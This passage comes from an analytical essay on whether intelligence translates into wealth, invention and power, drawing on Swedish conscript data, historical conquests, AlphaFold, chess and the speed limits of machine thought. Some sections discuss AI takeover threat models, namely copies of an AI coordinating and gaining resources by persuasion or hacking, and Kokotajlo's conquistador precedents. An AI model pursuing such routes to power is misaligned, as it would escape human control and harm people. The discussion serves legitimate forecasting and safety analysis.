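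This weakens the argument that intelligence ranks first because it builds the other capacities. Thousands of people, both ordinary and exceptional, developed the engines over several generations, each trained by the one before. The history shows that intelligence was necessary, but not that a smarter inventor would have contributed more than another thousand mechanics.

A superhuman mind could, however, reduce the need for some of the other causes. Cheap coal mattered because early engines wasted so much of it. An inventor who could have gone straight to an engine burning 2 pounds per horsepower-hour would have had customers in France as well as Newcastle. British engineers took more than a century to reach that efficiency. They spent some of that time on design and the rest learning to make boilers that could hold the pressure and cylinders that fitted, skills that even a perfect drawing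 would not have given them.

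## How far cleverness brings success and power to people and nations

Economists cannot observe a superhuman mind, but they can check whether cleverer people earn more, invent more or gain more power than others. Some of the best evidence comes from Sweden, where the armed forces used to test the reasoning, personality, fitness and height of nearly every man at 18 or 19. Researchers can therefore compare several capacities in the same men, measured before their careers began.

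### Ability and pay

Lindqvist and Vestman (2011), in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, studied the 2006 pay of 14,703 Swedish men born between 1965 and 1974. Each man had taken a written test of cognitive ability, with questions on word meanings, logic, shapes and technical problems. A psychologist had also interviewed him for about 25 minutes and given him a grade for qualities such as persistence, social skills and emotional stability. Lindqvist and Vestman call these qualities noncognitive ability, though they admit that most of them involve some thinking.

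The table shows the estimated effect of scoring one standard deviation higher, which would take an average man past about a third of the others.

| Outcome | Cognitive ability | Noncognitive ability |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, all jobs | +8.9% | +6.9% |
| Wages, skilled jobs | about +6% | about +5% |
| Wages, managers | about +4% | about +5% |
| Wages, unskilled jobs | about +1% | about +3% |
| Chance of receiving unemployment support during the year | −1.5 points | −2.4 points |

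The rows for separate kinds of job compare men with the same education and experience. This hides some of the value of cognitive ability, which raises pay partly by helping men get a degree. The interview grades also contained more error than the written test, which hides some of the effect of the ability they measured. When Lindqvist and Vestman corrected for this error, the two abilities had about the same effect on wages.

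Personality mattered most among the lowest earners. Raising every man's noncognitive score by one standard deviation would increase earnings at the tenth percentile by an estimated 43 per cent, two and a half to four times the effect of cognitive ability. Men with low interview grades were more often out of work, and a clever man with a low grade could easily be unemployed too.

At higher levels of cognitive ability, each further step raised wages by more than the last. Any guess about a superhuman mind depends heavily on this curve. If every standard deviation added the same percentage to wages, a man ten standard deviations above the average would earn about 2.4 times the average wage. If Lindqvist and Vestman's curve continued that far, he would earn nearly ten times as much. Neither figure is a forecast, because the test gave the same top mark to everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations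 above the average.

Physical capacities had smaller effects. In *Work out or out of work*, Rooth (2011) found that men who had been fitter at 18 earned 4 to 5 per cent more, after allowing for family background. The premium fell to 2 per cent once he also allowed for noncognitive skills, so some of it probably came from the persistence that keeps people training. In a separate experiment, Rooth sent employers fictitious job applications. Mentioning skill at a sport raised the reply rate by about 2 percentage points, and by about twice that for physically demanding jobs. This agrees with the evidence from Brazil and Bangladesh that strength pays best in manual work.

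Researchers disagree about whether the highest earners are also the cleverest. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the ability of men at different levels of pay. Their results for 59,000 Swedish conscripts, as quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution, show that average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between occupations such as accountant, doctor, judge and member of parliament were also unrelated to ability.

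A plateau of this kind could appear even if greater ability still improved everyone's chances of earning more. Suppose bright men usually earn more, but the largest salaries go to people who joined the right company at the right time. The top group would then contain many lucky men of moderate ability. The plateau is also in dispute. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* reports that the link between ability and earnings instead becomes steeper near the top.

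### Chief executives and politicians

High pay is only a rough sign of influence, but the Swedish records also cover people who run companies and governments. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) examined 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom had run a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets of at least $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83 per cent of men in cognitive ability, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. He had also scored higher than 92 per cent in noncognitive ability and was taller than 74 per cent.

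Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive. Noncognitive ability had a weight of 58 per cent, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. An extra centimetre of height improved a man's chances about as much as an extra 0.9 IQ points.

The median large-company chief executive was in the top 5 per cent of men on the three traits combined. But for every large-company chief executive, more than 100 other men in corporate management had a better combination of traits than that median and did not run a large company during those years. The traits also explained only about a tenth of the pay premium. Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still earned 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues allowed for the traits. Experience, connections, ambition, luck and abilities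 that the tests missed may account for much of the rest.

The pattern in politics is similar. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, matched the test scores with records of everyone who had stood for a Swedish town council or the national parliament since 1982. Among the men, mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average in cognitive ability and members of parliament about 0.84, or IQs of roughly 110 and 113. Scores rose with each step from unsuccessful candidate to councillor, mayor and member of parliament.

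A privileged upbringing could have produced both the high scores and the political careers, so Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their siblings. The gap in cognitive scores between them was still 70 per cent of the gap between politicians and the whole population. The fathers of elected councillors had also earned about as much as other men, so councillors did not come mainly from wealthy families.

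Doctors had the highest cognitive scores of any profession that Dal Bó and colleagues examined. Academic social scientists also outscored the mayors, but their leadership scores were among the lowest. Intelligence helps people reach positions of power in Sweden, but those positions do not go to the most intelligent people. The evidence is weaker for genius, because the best 4 per cent of men all received the same top mark. Parties that compete for voters in a stable democracy may also choose leaders differently from an army or a dictator's court.

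### Who becomes an inventor

A person's salary may be far less than what others gain from the work. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor. Invention is therefore a better test than salary of how intelligence affects technology.

In *The Social Origins of Inventors*, the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues combined Finnish patent records with family incomes and IQ scores from military service. IQ predicted becoming an inventor more strongly than becoming a doctor or lawyer. The link between IQ and inventing remained when they compared brothers close in age, who had grown up in much the same home. A high IQ also raised the odds of becoming an inventor more for sons of richer fathers, which suggests that some able children from poorer families never got the chance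 to invent.

Alex Bell and colleagues measured that loss in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019). They linked 1.2 million inventors to tax records and found that children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. Mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap between children from richer and poorer families.

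Bell and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to exposure. Children who grew up near inventors in a particular field were more likely to patent in that field. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if they grew up near women who did, while male inventors nearby had no such effect on them. General intelligence could explain why a child becomes an inventor, but hardly why one from Minneapolis, a centre of the medical device industry, goes into medical devices and one from Silicon Valley into computers.

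In the 1970s psychologists running an American study identified 1,650 children who, by the age of 13, were in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning. Four decades later they had produced 681 patents, 85 books and more than 7,500 academic articles. Within the study's top 1 per cent, the highest-scoring quarter earned more patents and doctorates than the lowest-scoring quarter.

So at least in science and technology, extra ability keeps helping well above the level of a typical chief executive. But the children had volunteered for a talent search, and the tests and the attention that followed may have encouraged them. They also succeeded in universities and companies that already had the equipment and colleagues they needed.

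### Test scores and national wealth

If each clever person benefits others, intelligence should matter more for a country than for an individual. *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (2012), by the economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann, compared pupils' scores in international mathematics and science tests with economic growth in 50 countries between 1960 and 2000. In countries that scored one standard deviation higher, output per person grew about 2 percentage points faster each year. After 40 years, that would make a country about 2.2 times as rich as one that started level with it.

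This effect is far larger than the 8.9 per cent wage gain in Sweden, although a standard deviation is a very large difference between countries. Hanushek and Woessmann regard the tests as a measure of what schools teach rather than of inborn intelligence.

Growth could also have raised the scores, since richer countries can spend more on schools and children's health. To check this, Hanushek and Woessmann studied immigrants in the United States. Those from countries with high test scores earned more if they had gone to school in their home country, but not if they had gone to school in America. This supports the view that the skills themselves are valuable, but it cannot show how much they contribute to national growth. The link between scores and growth is also stronger because of a few East Asian countries with high scores and very fast growth, and many of the tests were taken after much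 of the growth had happened. The education researchers Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye found a much weaker link when they compared scores with growth in later years.

The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* that a nation's average IQ matters much more than a person's own. He and the psychologist W. Joel Schneider estimated that an individual's wages rise by about 1 per cent with each additional IQ point, and that this explains only about a sixth of the relation between national IQ and national income. As Patel summarises the argument, the rest comes from effects on other people, because smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can organise large projects such as making semiconductors.

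Improving a whole team can help far more than improving one member. Suppose a product has ten parts, each made by a different worker, and one faulty part ruins it. If each worker succeeds 95 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of the products work. Raising one worker's success rate to 99 per cent increases that figure only to about 62 per cent, while raising everyone's increases it to about 90 per cent.

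But the data on national IQ are much worse than the school test data. The best-known collection, by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, had no test results for many countries and filled the gaps with neighbouring countries' scores. Some of its other figures came from small groups that did not represent the country. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found an average IQ of about 82, whereas Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. Poor nutrition, disease, little schooling and unfamiliar tests can also lower scores. A correlation between these scores and national income is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if only intelligence changed, and no evidence of inborn differences between peoples.

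Jones's mechanisms do not depend on the disputed data. If the mechanisms work, raising everyone's intelligence would do more for the world than raising one person's by the same amount.

### Whether intelligence brings power

In his May 2026 essay, Patel writes that if intelligence means success in reaching goals, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it instead means skill with abstract ideas, physicists have more of it than presidents but do not run the world.

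Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to work together. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. Games such as Go are a misleading guide to power because they reward strategic reasoning and leave out almost everything else that matters in politics.

Patel also suggests that extreme power may be even less closely related to abstract reasoning than to height. The Swedish evidence suggests the opposite, at least for company bosses, who differed from other men more in cognitive ability than in height. National rulers may be different, but this is hard to check because there are few of them and their test results are rarely published.

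Some readers replied to Patel that a trait can be essential to power even if the most powerful people do not have the most of it. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Nearly everyone who competes for high office is fairly intelligent, so other qualities decide who wins. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence is irrelevant to power, but it does not show that doubling a president's reasoning ability would make them much more powerful.

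The answer also depends on which mental abilities become superhuman. In an interview on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the neurobiologist Mark Changizi says people tend to reserve the word "intelligence" for things the brain does badly, such as chess, and overlook what it does well, such as knowing what to say and in what tone. If engineers also made those abilities superhuman, the result would resemble an extraordinary politician more than an extraordinary physicist. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but doubts that training AI systems on tasks such as coding brings them much closer to power. He expects automated firms to win through ordinary competition and does not expect a single AI to outwit everyone.

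In another reply, a reader argued that a single AI is already a group, because it can duplicate itself and share its memories, and that AI systems will communicate with one another more easily than with people. When Patel's essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter made a longer version of this argument, imagining thousands of nearly identical copies that combined a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people and all pursued the same goal. Human leaders spend much of their effort getting people with different interests to cooperate, and such copies would need far less persuading.

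This is a serious objection to any argument based on lone geniuses, but copying would remove only part of the need for trust. The copies would still depend on people or machines outside the group for electricity, equipment and legal permission. They might buy these as a company does, win them by persuasion or take them by hacking. The copies might also have conflicting aims if their owners gave them different instructions, and they would tend to make the same mistakes.

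### Cortés and Pizarro

Small groups of outsiders have sometimes gained power over people who had no reason to trust them. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts developments in AI, argues that the Spaniards had an advantage, but not a vast one, in technology and in military and diplomatic cunning. He infers that an AI system might also take power without an enormous lead.

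Historians such as Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, stress that the Spaniards did not win alone. Tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers fought beside Cortés at the siege of Tenochtitlan, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox had already killed many of the city's people, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war that had divided the Inca empire.

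Kokotajlo accepted part of this criticism and added that such takeovers may require a time of chaos. His third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, partly answers the point about disease. Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean, where people had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans.

Cortés's alliances fit both Patel's account of power and Kokotajlo's. He could not have taken Tenochtitlan without persuading other people to fight, which is how Patel thinks power works. But he had no authority in Mexico when he landed and gained allies within months, which fits Kokotajlo's account. His interpreter, Malintzin, helped him learn which peoples resented Aztec rule. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for joining him, so their decision was not simply a product of his cunning.

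There is no reason to think that the Spaniards who conquered the Aztecs and the Incas were born more intelligent than the people they defeated. They had steel weapons, horses, ocean-going ships and experience of earlier conquests in the Caribbean, so their victories are mainly evidence about the effects of knowledge and equipment. These advantages did not guarantee success. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with similar weapons but without a reliable interpreter or strong local allies, and only four of them survived.

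## General ability compared with superhuman narrow skills

Nobody has yet made a person's general intelligence superhuman, but engineers have built machines that far surpass people at single mental skills. Computers overtook people at arithmetic in the 1940s, at chess in the 1990s and at predicting protein shapes in about 2020. Some of these advances have affected the world much more than others, and how far the machines surpass people explains little of the difference.

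### Arithmetic

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares 253 computing devices with a person working by hand. Its unit of computing power is the speed of someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80.

Early machines were only modestly better than that. In 1909 Burroughs, which sold adding machines, reported that a clerk using one could do sums in a minute and a half that took nine minutes by hand. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion added columns of 50 numbers in 75 seconds on average, while the US Army's best calculator operator in Japan took 120 seconds.

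Electronic computers were soon far faster than both men. Nordhaus had a desktop computer perform a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds. A person taking seven seconds over each would need about 220,000 years without a break. By 2006, calculating by machine was 7 trillion times cheaper than calculating by hand after inflation, and 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages. For every hour they worked, Americans had machine calculation equal to the work of about a thousandth of a clerk in 1900 and about a trillion clerks in 2005. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost was still falling fast, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

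People did not become a trillion times better off, partly because each extra calculation was probably worth less as calculation became cheaper, as Nordhaus points out. A company that can afford only a few calculations uses them for payroll, and once it has billions to spare it uses them to animate the icons on a screen. Computers were also a small part of the economy for a long time. Together with software and office equipment, they made up 0.1 per cent of American capital in 1945 and 2.3 per cent in 2000. By Nordhaus's reasoning, the same rate of improvement mattered about 23 times as much in 2000 as in 1945. Steam also had a small effect at first because it was a small part of the economy.

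Computing grew because arithmetic, though a narrow skill, turned out to have a very wide range of uses. Calculating machines improved slowly until about 1945, when programmable computers began to replace them. Engineers then learned to represent text, pictures and sound as numbers, so a machine that does only simple operations on numbers can edit a film or connect a telephone call.

### Chess

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second. Programs have since gone much further ahead, as players' ratings show. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

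1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Magnus Carlsen's chess rating peaked at 2,882, the highest any person has reached, and some lists rate the best programs above 3,600. A gap of 700 points implies that the program would score about 98 per cent against him. This comparison is rough because the programs' ratings come mainly from games against other programs.

Superhuman chess programs changed how professionals prepare and made cheating easier, but they had little effect on anything else. Few jobs require playing chess, spectators still prefer to watch people play, and Deep Blue could not play other games, even draughts.

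How later programs learned mattered more than how well they played. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind described fully in 2018, used the same method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, although each trained version could play only one game. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155 games and lost 6.

### Protein structures

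A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s researchers have published about 130,000 different structures. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts a structure from the order of the amino acids, often about as accurately as an experiment. Its free database holds over 200 million predictions.

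How scientists have used the predictions is a better measure of their worth than the cost of finding that many structures by experiment. At $100,000 each, the structures would have cost $20 trillion, but nobody would have paid for most of them.

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins that already had an experimental structure with proteins whose structure AlphaFold revealed for the first time. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) measured how much of each protein AlphaFold predicts with high confidence, rather than dividing proteins into two groups. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with others in structural biology.

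| Study | Research output | Novelty or practical use |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Total experimental structures almost unchanged | 16–25% more papers on newly revealed proteins, relative to the others; no clear rise in early drug tests |
| Mohnen and Gans | 41% more experimental structures for proteins that AlphaFold covers fully | 64% more work on proteins already solved; no rise in first structures |
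| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | 45–49% more structures submitted; 2.5% more papers per researcher | More unusual structures; papers twice as likely to receive citations in clinical articles |

The studies partly disagree. Hill and Stein found little change in the total number of experiments or in how well AlphaFold predicts the proteins researchers choose. Mohnen and Gans, who adjusted for what scientists already knew about each protein, found that work shifted towards familiar ones. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found more unusual structures, but scientists who adopt a new tool early may already be more adventurous, and statistical matching can remove only part of that difference. Google DeepMind supported this last study, though the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the methods.

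AlphaFold made some experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method of determining protein structures, researchers often need a similar known structure to interpret their measurements. Hill and Stein report that for proteins with no close known relative, AlphaFold predictions eventually became the starting structure in more than half of the experiments that named one. Experiments are still necessary because about a tenth of the amino acids that AlphaFold places with very high confidence are significantly out of position. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape it takes when a drug is attached.

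Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so better knowledge of protein structures should eventually help drug designers. Hill and Stein found no clear increase in the first three years in published tests of whether small molecules bind to the proteins with newly revealed structures, though their estimates are imprecise and companies keep many of their tests private. Researchers also can't tell from a protein's shape alone whether it causes a disease. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) adds that a promising molecule may still be toxic or fail to dissolve, and must pass clinical trials.

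It is too early to call this a failure, because a new drug usually takes more than ten years to reach patients. Basic research on the newly revealed proteins is also growing, and by 2024 it was 35 to 40 per cent higher relative to research on the other proteins. Google DeepMind (2025) cites Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company founded in 2021, as one of the most exciting results of AlphaFold. So far, though, the evidence shows that a superhuman skill has sped up one stage of a long process.

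### Why electric motors took so long to pay off

Economists call a technology with very wide effects a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies*, identified three features: many industries use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in those industries. Chess programs keep improving but lack the other two features. AlphaFold has prompted new methods, but mostly within biology. Computers have all three features, and Nordhaus suggests they may be the ultimate general-purpose technology, "aside from humans".

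The need for further inventions can delay the benefits by decades. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used electric motors to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories.

Many factories that did switch replaced their steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. This saved little, because the shafts still had to turn when only a few machines were in use, and the building still had to be strong enough to hold them. The larger gains came when engineers put a motor on each machine. They could then design lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But a company with a sound old building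 had little reason to tear it down.

Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and David attributed roughly half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors. Superhuman intelligence may not raise productivity until firms reorganise as thoroughly as factories did for electric motors. Unlike a motor, an intelligent machine could help plan the reorganisation.

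### Filling the gaps between tasks

The main argument for generality is that most jobs combine many tasks. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks that each take an hour. A tool that does one of them instantly cuts the project from ten hours to nine. A general system that is twice as fast at everything cuts it to five hours, which saves as much time as five tools that each do a different task instantly.

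Nine such tools would leave only one hour of work, but someone would have to build them all, pass results from one to the next and notice when a result made no sense. There would also be no tool for a problem that nobody had foreseen. A system that can learn any task could do the connecting work and handle unforeseen problems. In drug discovery, it could use AlphaFold's prediction, read the research on the protein, choose a molecule and plan the tests, although the tests would still take time.

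This argument depends on one system being able to learn all these tasks. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that "intelligence" is a single ability that engineers could increase. In a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*, he compared it with "betterness". People improve cars, songs and schools, but nobody expects to discover a general theory of betterness that would improve them all. The research group AI Impacts summarises his view as the claim that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. If he is right, making a machine more intelligent means making many separate improvements.

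### Intelligence as a kind of strength

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander defends the idea of general intelligence by comparing it with general strength. To say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling and many other things, and it doesn't require believing in a mysterious substance called strength. The word is useful because people with strong arms usually have strong legs too, and we would need separate words if the two were unrelated.

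Mental abilities are related in a similar way. Alexander reports a correlation of 0.72 between scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test. The correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands is only slightly higher, at 0.76. Still, one SAT score accounts for only about half of the variation in the other, so many good writers struggle with mathematics. Kasparov reportedly scored 135 on an IQ test when he was probably the best chess player in the world. That is around the 99th percentile, but many people who are much worse at chess score higher.

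Alexander therefore agrees with Hanson that intelligence is a bundle of skills, but they disagree about whether the skills improve together. Health, schooling and brain biology affect many human skills at once, just as testosterone affects every muscle. A machine's skills need not be correlated in the same way, since a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but cannot write a sentence. Alexander's better evidence is that AI models improved at many tasks together as they became larger and were trained on more data. GPT-4, for example, did better than GPT-2 on both verbal and mathematical tests.

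In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed interprets more recent progress differently. He thinks that AI systems become good at what they practise, and that companies now have to train many skills separately. He cites Mechanize, a company that makes training exercises for AI, which describes an engineer spending a week on an exercise to correct a single weakness. AI has improved quickly at programming partly because the internet contains vast amounts of actual code. For negotiating or running a company, the internet mostly contains descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to learning chess from commentary without seeing the games.

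Reed adds that an AI system isolated in a data centre could not reliably tell whether it was improving. On one well-known programming test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He concludes that superhuman ability in most fields will require practice in the real world.

Companies might also train programming separately because customers pay for it, so this practice does not prove that skills fail to transfer. Reed concedes that training may generalise better than he thinks. But his argument weakens the inference that superhuman skill at programming would bring superhuman skill at management or diplomacy.

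### Tools that improve tools

Even a collection of narrow tools could advance rapidly if the tools improved one another. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which they argued about this in 2008. Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that uses each of its tools to improve the others and keeps the improvements secret until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Such loops of improvement are common, but their gains usually run out quickly. Hanson counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

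Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Few people have ever had such a lead in such an important technology. Yet the team did not become dramatically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of makers and users, as well as a few great ones.

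Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly one improvement can be used to make the next. He thinks this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A computer mouse saves a programmer some time but doesn't improve the brain that designs the next program. A machine that improved its own ability to design would be improving the part that does most of the designing. Hanson answered that he did not see why AI systems would build on past gains more than human teams with tools do.

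Engelbart's experience is good evidence that better tools do not automatically make their inventors unbeatable. But it is weak evidence about machines that can invent, because people still had to do all the inventing with his tools.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed a middle position he calls comprehensive AI services. Many specialised systems would each do a limited job, such as translating a contract or designing a circuit, and some would develop new services. Together they could do everything a general intelligence could, without any one system having broad goals of its own.

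Drexler's proposal does not show that narrow skills are enough. If some services can create a new one for any task, the collection is general even though its parts are not. The practical disagreement is about whether a collection would work as well as a single system. Specialised services may be easier to check and control, but information can get lost when one service passes work to another, and an unfamiliar problem may be hard to divide into parts before anyone understands it.

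### Broad automation or better research

General ability might be most valuable for doing ordinary work rather than making brilliant discoveries. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue this about AI in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), a response to the heads of leading AI companies, who often present faster science as AI's main benefit.

Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett estimate that research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points, or a fifth of the total. Roughly half came from giving workers more machines and other capital. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing methods.

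They also compare elasticities. The table shows what each one implies if the input doubles and the elasticity stays the same.

| Input that doubles | Elasticity | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| All labour | 0.6 | 52% |
| R&D, on Erdil and Barnett's estimate | about 0.12 | 9% |
| R&D, if it causes all growth in total factor productivity | 0.3 | 23% |

Erdil and Barnett add that full automation of research would be difficult. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. The others included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning studies. They expect machines to take over many other, more routine jobs before machines can do everything a scientist does. They also doubt that automating AI research alone would speed up AI progress much, because researchers need computing power for experiments.

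Their growth figures probably understate the importance of research. In standard growth theory, companies keep adding capital over the long run largely because new technology keeps making it worthwhile. A hospital adds capital when it buys a scanner, but somebody had to invent the scanner first. If invention stopped, the gains from buying more of the same machines would shrink.

The elasticities also don't settle where to use the first AI workers. Erdil and Barnett say that the economy spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. Doubling all labour would therefore take about 20 times as many extra workers as doubling the research workforce, but would add only about six times as much output. By this rough calculation, each extra worker would add more than three times as much output in research as in the economy as a whole. The calculation ignores laboratory equipment, and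 the advantage would shrink as more AI workers joined research. An employer might still prefer to automate ordinary work, because most of the benefit of research goes to other people.

Critics of the essay also expect AI research to be automated unusually early because researchers' salaries are high, regulation is light, failed experiments do little harm, and AI companies know this work better than any other. By September 2026, AI systems could complete AI research tasks lasting hours or days. This fits the critics' prediction but does not refute Erdil and Barnett, whose claim is about automating the whole job.

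Economic growth may also be the wrong measure. A cure for a common cancer could matter far more to people than its effect on national income suggests. Governments also care about power relative to their rivals, which might depend more on faster progress in chips, weapons and cyberattacks than on cheaper accounting and customer service.

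## Thinking faster compared with thinking better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a fully general mind can be superhuman. A speed superintelligence thinks as a person does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that divide the work. A quality superintelligence can solve problems that people in practice cannot, just as people can do things that a dog could never learn, however long it lived.

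Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* uses Einstein to illustrate the difference. He took about eight years to work out general relativity, and a machine that did it in an hour would be superhuman in speed. A team of geniuses at his level would be a collective superintelligence.

How much credit speed deserves for what machine minds achieve depends on which of the three matters most.

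### Neurons and chips

A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor completes two billion or more cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve signals travel at up to about 120 metres a second, and light travels 2.5 million times as fast. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, similar ratios are among his reasons for thinking that machines could become far more intelligent than any biological mind.

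Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a simulation of a whole human brain on fast hardware. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes his calculation that a simulation running 10,000 times as fast as a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed of a brain, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the laws of physics permit minds that think at least tens of thousands of times as fast as people.

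A machine would think much more slowly in practice than physics permits, because a thought takes an enormous number of operations. The brain's roughly 100 trillion connections work at once, whereas a chip has far fewer circuits and has to reuse them. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) that one second of human thought would take an H100, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, between a tenth of a second and a full second. By this estimate, a chip whose parts are millions of times faster than neurons would think only one to ten times as fast as a person.

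An AI company could make one mind faster by spreading it over more chips. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine future AI researchers that work 50 times as fast as people and need about ten H100 chips each. The same ten chips could instead run 50 researchers at human speed, or somewhat more than 50, because slower copies use chips more efficiently. The 50-fold figure includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so the thinking would be at most about 17 times as fast.

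### The part of a project that is not thinking

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project that consists of thinking, just as faster digging did nothing to speed up the carting. The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. If thinking takes a share *f* of a project's time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

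Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 80 of them are spent thinking. If thinking becomes 50 times as fast, those 80 days shrink to 1.6. The other 20 remain, so the project takes 21.6 days and runs about 4.6 times as fast.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 50 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking is a million times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 5.0 |
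| 95% | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 34 | 100 |

For most of these projects, the share of time spent on work other than thinking matters far more than whether thinking is 50 or a million times as fast. But the law assumes that this other work stays the same, and better thinking could change it.

A 50-week project might consist of ten rounds, each with four weeks of thinking and a one-week experiment. Someone who thought 50 times as fast would finish in 10.8 weeks, and no increase in thinking speed could bring that below ten. Someone who thought at the normal pace but chose experiments well enough to need only three would finish in 15 weeks. A person with both advantages would need just over three weeks.

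Thinking faster can also make thinking somewhat better, since a fast thinker has more time to plan each experiment while the previous one runs. How much this helps is uncertain. One reader who commented on *Slow corporations* suspected that the benefits of thinking longer about an experiment diminish sharply.

### Why more minds cannot replace a faster one

A faster mind finishes a proof sooner, but extra minds do not help with steps that must be done in order. Extra minds may add little even to tasks with no fixed order. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one.

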